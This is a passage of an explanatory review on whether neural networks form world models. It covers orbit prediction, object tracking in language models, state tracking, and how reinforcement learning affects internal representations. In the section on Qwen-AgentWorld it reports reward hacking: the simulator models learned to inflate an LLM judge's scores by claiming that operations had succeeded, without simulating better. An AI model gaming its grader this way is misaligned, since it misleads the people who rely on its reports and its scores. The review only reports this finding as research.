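This law describes the small experiments well but is a very bad guide to how much data would have fixed the orbit model. Liu and colleagues fitted it to models with two layers, between 64 and 1,024 bins, and at most about 100,000 tokens. For the orbit model's 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about 0.0000001. The actual error was 0.14, more than a million times larger. The orbit model had a different task and architecture, so this isn't a clean test, but Liu and colleagues also saw improvement slow down markedly in their own larger runs.

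### Ellipses or forces

A simpler solution is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. A likely reason, identified by Liu and colleagues, is that small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the star or flies off. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect input. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat the best choice of bins at every data size tested.

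The resulting model still wasn't Newtonian. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When the model could see only the latest two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the forces and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

Two positions are enough because of how Newtonian motion works. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

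next = 2 × current − previous + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion at the same velocity, and the last corrects for gravity. A model given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to calculate something like the acceleration.

This remedy depends on a simplification in Liu and colleagues' dataset, where every star has the same mass, so the planet's current position determines its acceleration. In the original experiment the stars differed in mass. A model with such a short context couldn't have solved that problem, because two positions aren't enough to determine how strongly a star pulls.

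The longer context also gave better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy therefore doesn't favour the force-based solution here. The ellipse-fitting model isn't obviously incoherent either, since ellipses describe these orbits correctly. Its world model is consistent but narrower, covering the shape of the orbits and not the forces that produce them. The researchers tested the force-based model with linear probes and not with the inductive bias probe, so we don't yet know whether it would do better on new tasks.

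### Better results at the same size

A model can improve even if it keeps the 7,000 bins. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained next-token orbit models with about 109 million parameters on 100,000 systems with one planet each. One version also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Across five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in forecast positions from 0.86 to 0.14 squared astronomical units, even though the model didn't use the extra output when forecasting.

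Learning forces was harder. With 25 force labels per orbit, the ordinary model's predicted directions had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. A version that used positions relative to the star and also learned how its own activations change over time reached 0.54, a partial improvement based on one pretraining run per model. More accurate forecasts also didn't always follow physical laws more closely, since the version with the most accurate positions conserved angular momentum less well than a simpler one.

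### Size, data and general language models

The plain-language summary of *From Kepler to Newton* states that "the key is not providing more data or larger models". The claim about data is too strong, since the paper's own law has the error falling quickly as data grows. The evidence better supports saying that more data helped, with diminishing returns, and that 20 billion tokens weren't enough with 7,000 bins. The evidence on model size is thin, because the main orbit models all have about 109 million parameters and the experiments on width used two-layer networks. Nobody in this debate has trained a much larger orbit model and repeated the force test.

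Changes in design had the clearest effects, but most of them relied on knowing something about the answer: that space is continuous, that angular momentum is constant, or that only the latest positions matter. It is less obvious what to assume for a model of ordinary text. Words aren't points on a line, and a general language model has been trained on Newton's laws as well as descriptions of motion. Even so, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recover the force law in a separate small test.

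The findings about varied data probably apply to other tasks too. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned language models on planning problems and found that training data covering more of the possible states, such as data from random walks, led to more accurate world models.

But even a model with a good shared map may not use new facts in every task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities without showing them the coordinates. Models trained on several kinds of question developed more similar internal maps, even when they had no kind of question in common. Park then took a model trained on all seven kinds and added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Fine-tuning on questions about angles let the model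 use the new cities in every task, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Both kinds of question depend on the same coordinates, so a model whose map was fully separate from its tasks should have learned equally well from either.

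## Objects and places in ordinary text: the effect of size and of training on code

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on data about one small world. A general language model reads about many different situations and has to work out the state of each from the text it is given. Researchers use the term entity tracking for working out the state of the people or objects in a text, such as where a key is or what is left in a box.

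### Seven boxes

The standard test uses boxes. This example has three of them and four instructions.

| Instruction | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock, jar |
| Remove the peach from Box 1 | empty | watch, apple | clock, jar |
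| Move the watch from Box 1 to Box 2 | empty | apple | clock, jar, watch |

At the end, Box 1 contains the apple. To work this out, a model has to combine the opening description with all four instructions. A model that only copied the opening description would answer "the peach", and one that listed everything that was ever in Box 1 would name three objects.

*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) uses seven boxes, up to three objects per box and up to 12 instructions. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects, in any order. The baseline guesses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

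They had good reason to be strict. In an earlier study of models reading about beakers of coloured liquid, a probe correctly identified the state of about three quarters of the beakers. Kim and Schuster found that 87.6% of all the beakers either had their original contents or were empty. The probe was right about 86.8% of these and 3.1% of the rest.

### Size or code?

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the opening description of the boxes. The best GPT-3.5 model beat the baseline throughout, and was still right more than a quarter of the time when seven instructions had affected the box. OpenAI had trained the GPT-3.5 models on code as well as text. All three GPT-3.5 models tested, including one not trained on human feedback, outperformed all three GPT-3 models. The two series were probably about the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. But OpenAI disclosed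 little about how it trained them, so something other than code could explain it.

In *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested whether training on code improves entity tracking in open models. They compared base models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The table shows accuracy on boxes that at least one instruction affected, calculated from the paper's detailed results. The random baseline scores 14%.

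| Base model | Parameters | Without added code | With added code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6% | 11% |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 18% | 40% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 49% | 59% |
| DeepSeek | 7 billion | 6% | 38% |
| Gemma | 8 billion | 24% | 30% |

Size and added code both helped models track objects. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better without added code than the 13-billion version did with it, so a model doesn't need specialised code training to track objects. It may still need some code, which developers now routinely include in ordinary pretraining data. The amount of code probably matters, since DeepSeek's code version was trained on 2 trillion extra tokens and Llama's on 500 billion.

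Training on code may help because predicting a program's text often requires knowing the current values of its variables. However, the code versions also had more training overall, and no model in the comparison received an equal amount of extra ordinary text. Extra training on mathematics added only about three percentage points to DeepSeek's code model, but it used much less data (120 billion tokens).

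The smallest models may also be more capable than their low scores suggest. The chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 25%, compared with 6% for the base model and 11% for the code version. Chat training uses far less text than pretraining, so it probably helped the model use an ability it already partly had.

### Short stories and small models

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, found tracking in much smaller models, using short stories instead of lists of boxes. In one story, a woman tidying her room puts a key in a basket, where she notices a photo. She then moves the key to a box and the photo to a bag. In the main test, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to two continuations, only one of which has her pick up an object from the right place.

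Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion (chance is 50%). The 410-million-parameter model matched the human participants, who averaged 79.3%, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects with made-up words or improbable things changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where such objects are usually kept. The Pythia models differ in size but share their training data, so this is some of the clearest evidence that adding parameters alone improves tracking.

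The difference in tasks is probably the main reason a model with 410 million parameters succeeded on the story test when one with 175 billion failed the box test. In the story test, the model has to identify where an object is, while in the box test it has to list what a box contains. In the example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the last sentence that names the object also gives its final location, so a model can answer correctly by finding that one sentence. To list the contents of a box, it has to find every sentence about the box and leave out the objects that were later removed. The stories are also smaller, with at most four objects and four locations.

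The scoring is more lenient too. Random guessing gets half the story questions right, and some wrong continuations are easy to reject. In one example, the character puts a photo in a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer the story never mentioned. A model could get this right just by assigning higher probability to words already in the story.

When models had to name the location themselves, they needed to be much larger. Versions of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions scored 55.3% with 1 billion parameters, 65.6% with 13 billion and 93.5% with 32 billion. People scored 75.3%, though on stories that excluded the hardest level. They also had at most 40 seconds to read a story and 15 seconds to answer, while a transformer can look back at every word. Kim and Schuster didn't formally test people on the boxes, but they report having no trouble themselves when they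 could see the text.

The two sets of results are compatible because small models can often find an object's last stated location, but combining many changes takes a larger model or different training. The story study can't show whether training on code is necessary, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 includes code.

### No running record

A model could solve the box test by keeping a record of every box and updating it after each instruction. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for such a record in Code Llama 13B. They trained probes on the activations at the last word before the answer, the second "the" in a prompt like "Box 1 contains the". The probes predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. But they identified the box that held a given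 object less than 30% of the time, where chance is about 12%. The model apparently gathers the relevant facts in parallel once the box in question is named, rather than working through the instructions one by one from layer to layer.

The Manhattan model, by contrast, updated the taxi's position as the ride went on. This difference matters for coherence because a model with a running record could answer questions about every box from the same record. A model that gathers the facts again for each question will give consistent answers about two boxes only if it gathers the facts correctly both times.

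This can fail when an object is removed. When Code Llama processes "Remove the jar from Box 2", it marks the jar as removed without tying the mark to Box 2. This shortcut works in the original test because there is only one of each object. Tang and colleagues wrote new examples in which it gives wrong answers. In one kind, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and the text says to remove the one in Box 0, so Box 3 should still contain a pill. The table shows how often the object wrongly disappeared from a model's answer.

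| Test | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Remove one of two identical objects | 56% | 27% |
| Remove an object, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from Code Llama's activations restored the missing object in 66% of failures in the first test and 73% in the second, which is good evidence that the mark causes these failures. Erasing it helped in only 24% of failures in the third test, where the model also has to get the order of the instructions right. Llama 3.1 did better on all three tests, but it is larger, newer and trained on different data, so the comparison can't show that size made the difference.

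### Reading a whole story from activations

*Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Liu used activations from a 7-billion-parameter model to recover the location of every object after every sentence of simple stories, with 98.1% accuracy. The decoder first infers where each person is and who holds each object, accounting for how these change from sentence to sentence. A fixed rule then assigns a held object its holder's location and keeps an object's location unchanged after someone puts it down.

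But the same decoder scored 98.5% when Liu gave it only the input embeddings of the words in each sentence, which the model's layers had not processed. The decoder can evidently do the tracking itself, as Liu acknowledges. Accuracy was between 97.2% and 98.7% for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, but this comparison of sizes is uninformative because the decoder would probably have done about as well without the models' layers.

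A simpler probe, which read each sentence's activations separately, identified people's locations only 50.9% of the time. That fits the finding that models don't keep a running record, though the probe used only one layer and one token per sentence.

### Shuffles and swaps

Transformers can learn more systematic methods when a task requires them. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to follow sequences of up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Some models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles into one, then combine the results in the next layer. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100.

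Other models first computed whether the total number of two-object swaps was odd or even, which rules out three of the six possible orders of three objects. They then used a similar layer-by-layer method to find the right order among the remaining three. Models that used the layer-by-layer method without the odd-or-even step generally did better on longer sequences.

Size had little effect on which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two methods, whereas Pythia models tended to learn the first if pretrained and the second if not. The researchers leave open whether models use either method for ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that models may not need either one for the box test, because its instructions always name the object that moves.

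An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes wouldn't name any object. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how much harder such an instruction makes tracking. It tests models on sequences of changes to variables. "Set x to 4" makes all earlier changes to x irrelevant, much like a sentence that gives an object's new location. "Add 5 to x" requires the old value of x, and "swap x and y" requires the old values of both.

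Two open models with 7 billion parameters scored about 90% on sequences that only set values, but no open model did better than chance when the sequences included swaps. Larger models did better overall, but wording also had a large effect. Some small models were nearly perfect on the easiest sequences in one format but close to chance when the same sequences were written as changes to spreadsheet cells. A model that converted both versions into the same internal state wouldn't show such a gap, so differences in wording may also explain part of the conflict between the box and story results.

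Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on sequences that only set values, but fell to chance accuracy on sequences with additions or swaps once the input reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These models are far more capable than GPT-3.5, but developers changed their size, data and training methods together, so the results can't show which change helped.

Architecture matters too. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained from scratch, didn't fully learn the sequences with swaps, even at the lengths used in training, while recurrent networks of the same size did. There are also theoretical limits on what a transformer can track in a single pass.

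### Maps of real and invented places

Language models also store facts about places and dates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of real places and the dates of historical events from Llama-2 models of several sizes. The probes were more accurate on the larger models. This ability differs from tracking changes within a text, because a city's coordinates stay the same from one text to the next. A model can learn them gradually from many documents and doesn't need to update them while reading.

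Lepori and colleagues studied layouts that exist only in the prompt, and found that models formed a representation of a grid of unrelated words but often failed to use it. The open models' best score was about 40%, but when the rule was "go one square down" on a four-by-four grid, simply picking a word that had appeared next to the given one would be right 33% of the time. The grid was also harder to find in the activations when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule, so the representation may have been partly lost by the time the models needed it.

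Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt gave every word's coordinates. Without the coordinates, they usually recognised that a walk came from a grid of the right size, but the grading didn't check whether they knew where each word belonged. Their main difficulty was therefore probably forming or using the layout rather than following the rules. Written reasoning didn't reliably solve this. Removing it consistently made Pro worse but sometimes made Flash substantially better.

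## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model

A model can represent a state and still fail to use it reliably, as the Manhattan model does on long rides. Reinforcement learning might reduce such failures, because rewarding correct answers favours anything that produces them, including better use of a state the model already represents.

Training might also build representations of state that the model lacked. Or, since a reward usually depends on only part of the state, training might discard the rest. Suppose a model earns a reward for correctly saying whether the walker is at one of the two ends of its line. Positions 2, 3 and 4 then have the same right answer, so the model can earn the reward without distinguishing them.

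| What reinforcement learning might do | Probes after training | Edits to the represented state | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build new representations of state | Read facts they couldn't read before | Start to change the output correctly | The model solves problems it never solved before, even in many attempts |
| Make better use of existing ones | Do about as well as before | Change the output more reliably | The model solves more often what it used to solve sometimes |
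| Discard state that doesn't affect the reward | Do worse on that part of the state | Stop changing the output | Answers to other questions about the same situation get worse |

All of these could happen to different facts in the same model. Behaviour alone is rarely enough to distinguish them, because a higher score could come from a better representation or from better use of an old one.

### Probes before and after training

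*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares four public versions of OLMo-2-7B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred answers, and after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning raised a probe's accuracy on state given in the prompt from 78.7% to 95.3%, and the later stages barely changed it. The model itself failed to recall that state in 194 of 400 cases before fine-tuning, 58 after it, 49 after training on preferred answers, and 48 after reinforcement learning. On this evidence, most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, although the probe's higher accuracy doesn't show that fine-tuning created the representation.

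A second experiment in the paper tracked a 7-billion-parameter model through 2,400 steps of GRPO on coding tasks. Recall fell from 59% to 51%, while the probe results showed no clear trend. The model apparently got worse at reporting a state that the probe could still read about as well as before.

Two other studies found similar stability. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes for the carried digits in arithmetic problems did about equally well across the models tested. But edits along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly, so it's unclear whether the models use the information the probes detect. *Represented but misread* (2026) looked at information about a text's authorship. Probes trained on a base model still worked on the post-trained model's activations for the text itself, but less well at the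 position where the model forms its answer. Authorship doesn't change from step to step, so this is weaker evidence about world models than the arithmetic result.

### What happens to facts that earn no reward

It is hard to tell whether a language model has discarded something without knowing exactly what it should have represented. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds that make it possible to calculate this. Each world has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a stream of tokens. The state has two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. The model sees only the tokens, so the best it can do is keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. Small transformers pretrained on such streams represent the belief state in their activations.

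At certain points the model has to choose a token as its answer. In the main design, every token belongs to a class, and the reward depends only on whether the class matches the task variable. Say that tokens A and B belong to the same class. They always earn the same reward, but the pretrained model prefers A after some histories and B after others, because the nuisance variable affects which one is likely to come next. After training, information about the nuisance variable can have suffered one of three fates:

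- It is erased if probes can no longer recover it.
- It is rerouted if probes can recover it but it no longer influences the model's answers.
- It is rescaled if it remains recoverable and influential but accounts for a smaller share of the variation in the activations.

To measure influence without a probe, the researchers swapped one history for another with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols, and checked whether the answer changed.

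The outcome depends largely on the penalty for departing from the reference model. With this penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer a probability

π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) · exp(q(a) / β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, q is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives A 30%, B 10%, C 40% and D 20%, only A and B earn a reward of 1, and β is 1. Training then moves the probabilities towards 48%, 16%, 24% and 12%. A is still three times as likely as B, because the formula multiplies both by the same number. If the original preference for A depended on the nuisance variable, the trained model's answers have to depend on it too.

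The small transformers behaved as the formula predicts. At β = 1, reinforcement learning preserved 100% of the nuisance variable's original influence. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same reward but preserved only 15%, even though probes recovered most of the information about the variable. In the demonstrations used for fine-tuning, the choice among equally good answers did not depend on the nuisance variable, and the model learned to choose the same way.

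Without a penalty, reinforcement learning also changed the path the information took. The transformers settled on a single token for each class, whatever the history. For GRPO, this happened when the penalty weight β fell below a threshold between 0.003 and 0.02. This matters in practice because, as Li and colleagues note, most current training recipes set the penalty to zero.

Training rarely erased information. In every transformer trained without weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters, information that helps predict the next token stayed above 90% of its original level. Information that matters only for later tokens, like the difference between the walker's positions 2 and 3, was more vulnerable, ending at 57% to 100% of its original level in ordinary runs. The researchers had to apply strong weight decay for 50,000 steps, ten times the usual length, to destroy it. Fine-tuned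 models then kept at most 1.2% of it, while a model trained by reinforcement learning with the penalty kept 64%.

In some worlds, the nuisance variable is needed to keep track of the task variable. Recurrent networks kept using it in those worlds under every kind of training. So a reward that depends on one part of a state can indirectly preserve a network's representation of another part. In the walker's case, a reward for recognising the ends over a long series of moves would be hard to earn without distinguishing the positions in between.

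Rescaling a variable can slow later learning that depends on it. Li and colleagues froze the trained networks and added a new readout to each that needed the nuisance variable. The less the network's activations varied with that variable, the longer the readout took to train. After a two-hundredfold reduction in this variation, probes could still recover the variable almost perfectly (R² = 0.93), but the network adapted no faster than an untrained one. A model could therefore keep its world model through reinforcement learning, pass a probing test, and still do badly on a transfer test that allows only a little fine-tuning.

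The results partly carry over to language models. In three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, probes recovered the belief state about equally well before and after post-training (R² changed by at most 0.05). The researchers also ran GRPO on two of the base models. With the penalty, the preferences between equally rewarded letters returned to those of the base model. Without it, they became ten to twenty times stronger, whereas in the small transformers they disappeared. Li and colleagues can't explain the difference. Their tasks end after one rewarded choice and involve no long chain of thought, so the results give little indication of how much state a reasoning model loses in a real training run.

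### Does a better world model help reinforcement learning?

A model's internal representation can also influence its training. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) studied this with Rubik's Cubes in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, and later revised the paper to add more models and a larger cube. The smaller cube, 2×2×2, has 24 coloured squares and about 3.67 million possible states, all solvable in 11 moves or fewer. A transformer reads the colours of a scrambled cube and writes a series of moves. It is not shown the cube after any move, so it has to work out the intermediate states itself.

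The researchers compared three recipes:

- Fine-tuning on shortest solutions only.
- Pretraining on random moves to predict the colour of every square after each move, followed by the same fine-tuning.
- Learning to predict colours and solutions at the same time.

The recipes that include colours train on state labels, so the resulting world models aren't implicit. But the labels let the researchers deliberately improve the representation and see what effect that has.

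Linear probes decoded the cube's state more accurately from models trained to predict colours. To test whether this representation affected the models' moves, the researchers replaced the represented cube with another that was equally far from the solution but shared none of its good next moves. Models trained to predict colours switched more often to a move that suited the new cube, so they relied more on the representation.

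The researchers then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. The table shows the percentage of 3×3×3 cubes solved. The middle column shows results for models that received more fine-tuning on the same data instead of GRPO.

| Recipe | First half of the data | More fine-tuning | GRPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| Colours, then solutions | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 |
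| Both at once | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 |

GRPO improved results more than extra fine-tuning did for every training recipe, and it helped the models trained on colours most. The gains can be much larger on difficult cubes. In a separate 2×2×2 experiment that used an eighth of the data for colours, GRPO raised success from 15.8% to 63.8% on cubes nine moves from the solution, but success on cubes five moves away fell from 97.4% to 94.7%.

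To measure the relationship more finely, Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of colour pretraining, which gave them 41 models for each cube. They then correlated each model's probe accuracy with its percentage-point gain from GRPO.

| Cube | All 41 models | Without the group with the lowest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2×2 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 3×3×3 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The weakest models break the pattern for different reasons on the two cubes. On the small cube they solved almost nothing before GRPO, so GRPO had hardly any successes to reinforce. On the large cube they started low and had more room to improve. These explanations are sensible, but the 0.84 still describes a small effect. When the 3×3×3 models are grouped by probe accuracy, the average gain ranges only from 4.7 to 6.0 points, and the model with no colour pretraining gained 6.4.

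On the small cube, the share of cubes a model solved before GRPO predicts its gain even better than probe accuracy does. The paper's published results give a correlation of about 0.99 across all 41 models. Probe accuracy may therefore not be the best explanation here either. Colour pretraining raises both probe accuracy and the initial success rate, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a good representation from the benefit of having more successes to reinforce. The representation may help mainly by making those first successes possible.

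The results from Gupta and colleagues are evidence that representation helps reinforcement learning. They report no probes of the models after GRPO, so the study also doesn't measure whether reinforcement learning improves representation.

### Model size, pretraining data and chess puzzles

Shen and colleagues asked what pretraining contributes when the model gets no labels for the state. They pretrained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on puzzles with one correct solution, rewarding a model only if it got every move right.

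Models that predicted human games better before reinforcement learning solved more puzzles after it. This relationship strengthened with more reinforcement learning computation, as the absolute rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99. The amount of pretraining data also predicted how quickly a model improved during reinforcement learning (the correlation with the logarithm of the number of tokens was 0.84). Given the same amount of data, larger models improved slightly faster, but size mattered less than data.

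For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of computation to give reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% to 32% as total computation grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a poorly pretrained model was an inefficient use of computation. The researchers found a similar pattern for a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, though they didn't vary the model's size.

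These results suggest that scale and reinforcement learning complement each other. Longer pretraining may work by giving the model a better board representation, which would fit both the Rubik's Cube results and the earlier probing studies of chess. This is only a plausible guess, since the evidence from Shen and colleagues is about moves and solved puzzles rather than internal representations.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

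If reinforcement learning built new world models, trained models should solve problems that their base models cannot. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96% on that problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues started the main dispute in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that reinforcement learning often raises pass@1, but base models match or beat the trained models on pass@k when k is large. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a training signal on problems the model never solves. On this view, training redistributes probability among solutions the model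 could already produce.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a small mathematics model, when it always picked its most likely next token, answered 29 school-level problems wrongly before training and correctly after it. The base model could already solve all 29 when 64 answers were sampled. But much longer training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning beyond better formatting.

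Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, argue that the limit comes from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. They report that rewards for partial progress can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. For the walker, such a reward would check every position the model writes down, not only the last. Reciting a quotation requires no world model, though, so this result doesn't show that a denser reward would produce a coherent state.

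*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion in the strictest way, as solving at least one problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. If the base model gives every token a nonzero probability, it would eventually write any solution by chance, so no trained model could meet this definition. In practice, whether training has added an ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed.

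The chess models show why the debate remains unsettled. As Yue and colleagues would predict, reinforcement learning consistently raised pass@1, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. But Shen and colleagues also examined the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move that the model already preferred.

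Shen and colleagues treat the promotion of unlikely correct moves as evidence against simple sharpening, but the strength of that evidence depends on how unlikely the moves were. A model would find a move with a 4% probability in about half of all sets of 16 attempts, so the base model could already find some of these moves through repeated sampling. In their written analyses, the trained models considered more and better alternatives, but still had trouble with continuations longer than five moves, where keeping track of the board is presumably hardest.

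Sharpening alone can make a world model look more coherent. Suppose a model judges whether the same statement is true after two histories that lead to the same state. If each judgment is independently right 70% of the time, the two agree 58% of the time. If training raises accuracy to 95%, they agree about 90% of the time, with no change in how the model represents the state. Sharpening can also increase agreement by making the judgments reliably wrong, as happened with some of the hard puzzles. Higher agreement after reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence of a new state representation unless someone also looks inside the model.

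*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an ongoing debate over whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or improves its use of those it has, and notes that base models already backtrack and check their own answers. The probing results are also easier to explain by better use of existing representations than by new ones. However, none of them comes from a long, large-scale run that trained a model to track a state, where new representations would be most likely to appear.

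### Rewards for predicting the next state

Most reinforcement learning rewards an answer and leaves the model to work out the state if it needs to. A more direct approach is to reward correct predictions of what an action will do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, does this with two models, of 35 and 397 billion parameters, that simulate the environments in which software agents work. For example, they predict what a computer terminal will print, given the history of a session and a new command. They are explicit world models, but they show what happens when a model is trained directly to predict the next state.

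The models first learned from records of real sessions, then from examples with written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and this score made up 90% of the reward. The rest came from programs that checked for exact correctness. The models soon learned to raise their scores by adding remarks that the operation had succeeded and every field was correct, which did not improve the simulation. The team had to restrict what the scoring model was shown and how it graded exact content.

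On the team's own benchmark, the full training raised the larger model's score from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100 and the smaller model's from 47.7 to 56.4. The smaller model gained more than twice as much and nearly caught up. Both gains are the combined effect of all three training stages.

A more revealing experiment used reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone. The score for simulating terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0, and the score for simulating a search engine rose from 20.2 to 32.0, with smaller gains in two other areas. The team concludes that training strengthened the model's general knowledge of how environments respond to actions. But terminal sessions contain little information about what a web search would return, and the gains outside terminals appeared within the first ten training steps. The model seems more likely to have learned to apply what it already knew, or to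 produce answers that the scoring model rates highly, than to have built a new world model.

The team then tested whether training a model on prediction would make it a better agent. After reinforcement learning on single predictions, a 35-billion-parameter model did better on all seven agent benchmarks, including some in areas the training hadn't covered. Its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. The predictions it made in its reasoning about what would happen next were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

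One task required setting up a mailing list. In its reasoning before the training, the model wrongly described the mail server as choosing a route for a message before checking that the recipient existed, and it kept changing the wrong settings until time ran out. After the training, it described the order correctly and fixed the list of recipients. This example illustrates how a better world model could lead to better actions, but it doesn't show that better predictions caused the average gain, because any extra reinforcement learning might have changed the model in other useful ways.

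In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility. They used a method from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which rewards an agent when its prediction resembles what the environment returns. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. One version was rewarded when its predictions resembled the true next observation. Another was rewarded when they resembled a real observation from a different moment, which was the wrong outcome. A coin flip decided the third version's reward.

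| Training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Wrong observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on wrong observations made the model much worse at predicting its world but still tripled its success rate. Training on coin flips raised single-attempt success by about 73% as much as training on true observations did, so correct information accounts for a small part of the improvement. Correct information even seemed to hurt when the prompt didn't list the available actions. In that version, the agent trained on true observations completed 52.9% of tasks within 64 attempts, and the one trained on coin flips completed 74.1%.

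Much of the gain in ALFWorld, even from random rewards, probably came from the agents acting in a more orderly way, with little change in their understanding of kitchens. The untrained agent failed to carry out an action in 63% of its steps, often because it had written one that the environment couldn't accept. After any of the three kinds of reinforcement learning, this fell to between 14% and 20%. The agents also got stuck in loops less often and considered more alternatives. Clay and colleagues suggest that random rewards can have such effects because, on a narrow set of prompts, they mostly reinforce whatever a model already tends to do, which helps if its usual behaviour is good.

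This weakens but doesn't refute the case that the Qwen team's gains came from a better world model. The Qwen agent was larger and far more competent to begin with, so it had less to gain from simply producing valid actions. The Qwen experiment didn't include a run with mismatched outcomes or one with random rewards, the controls that would settle the question.

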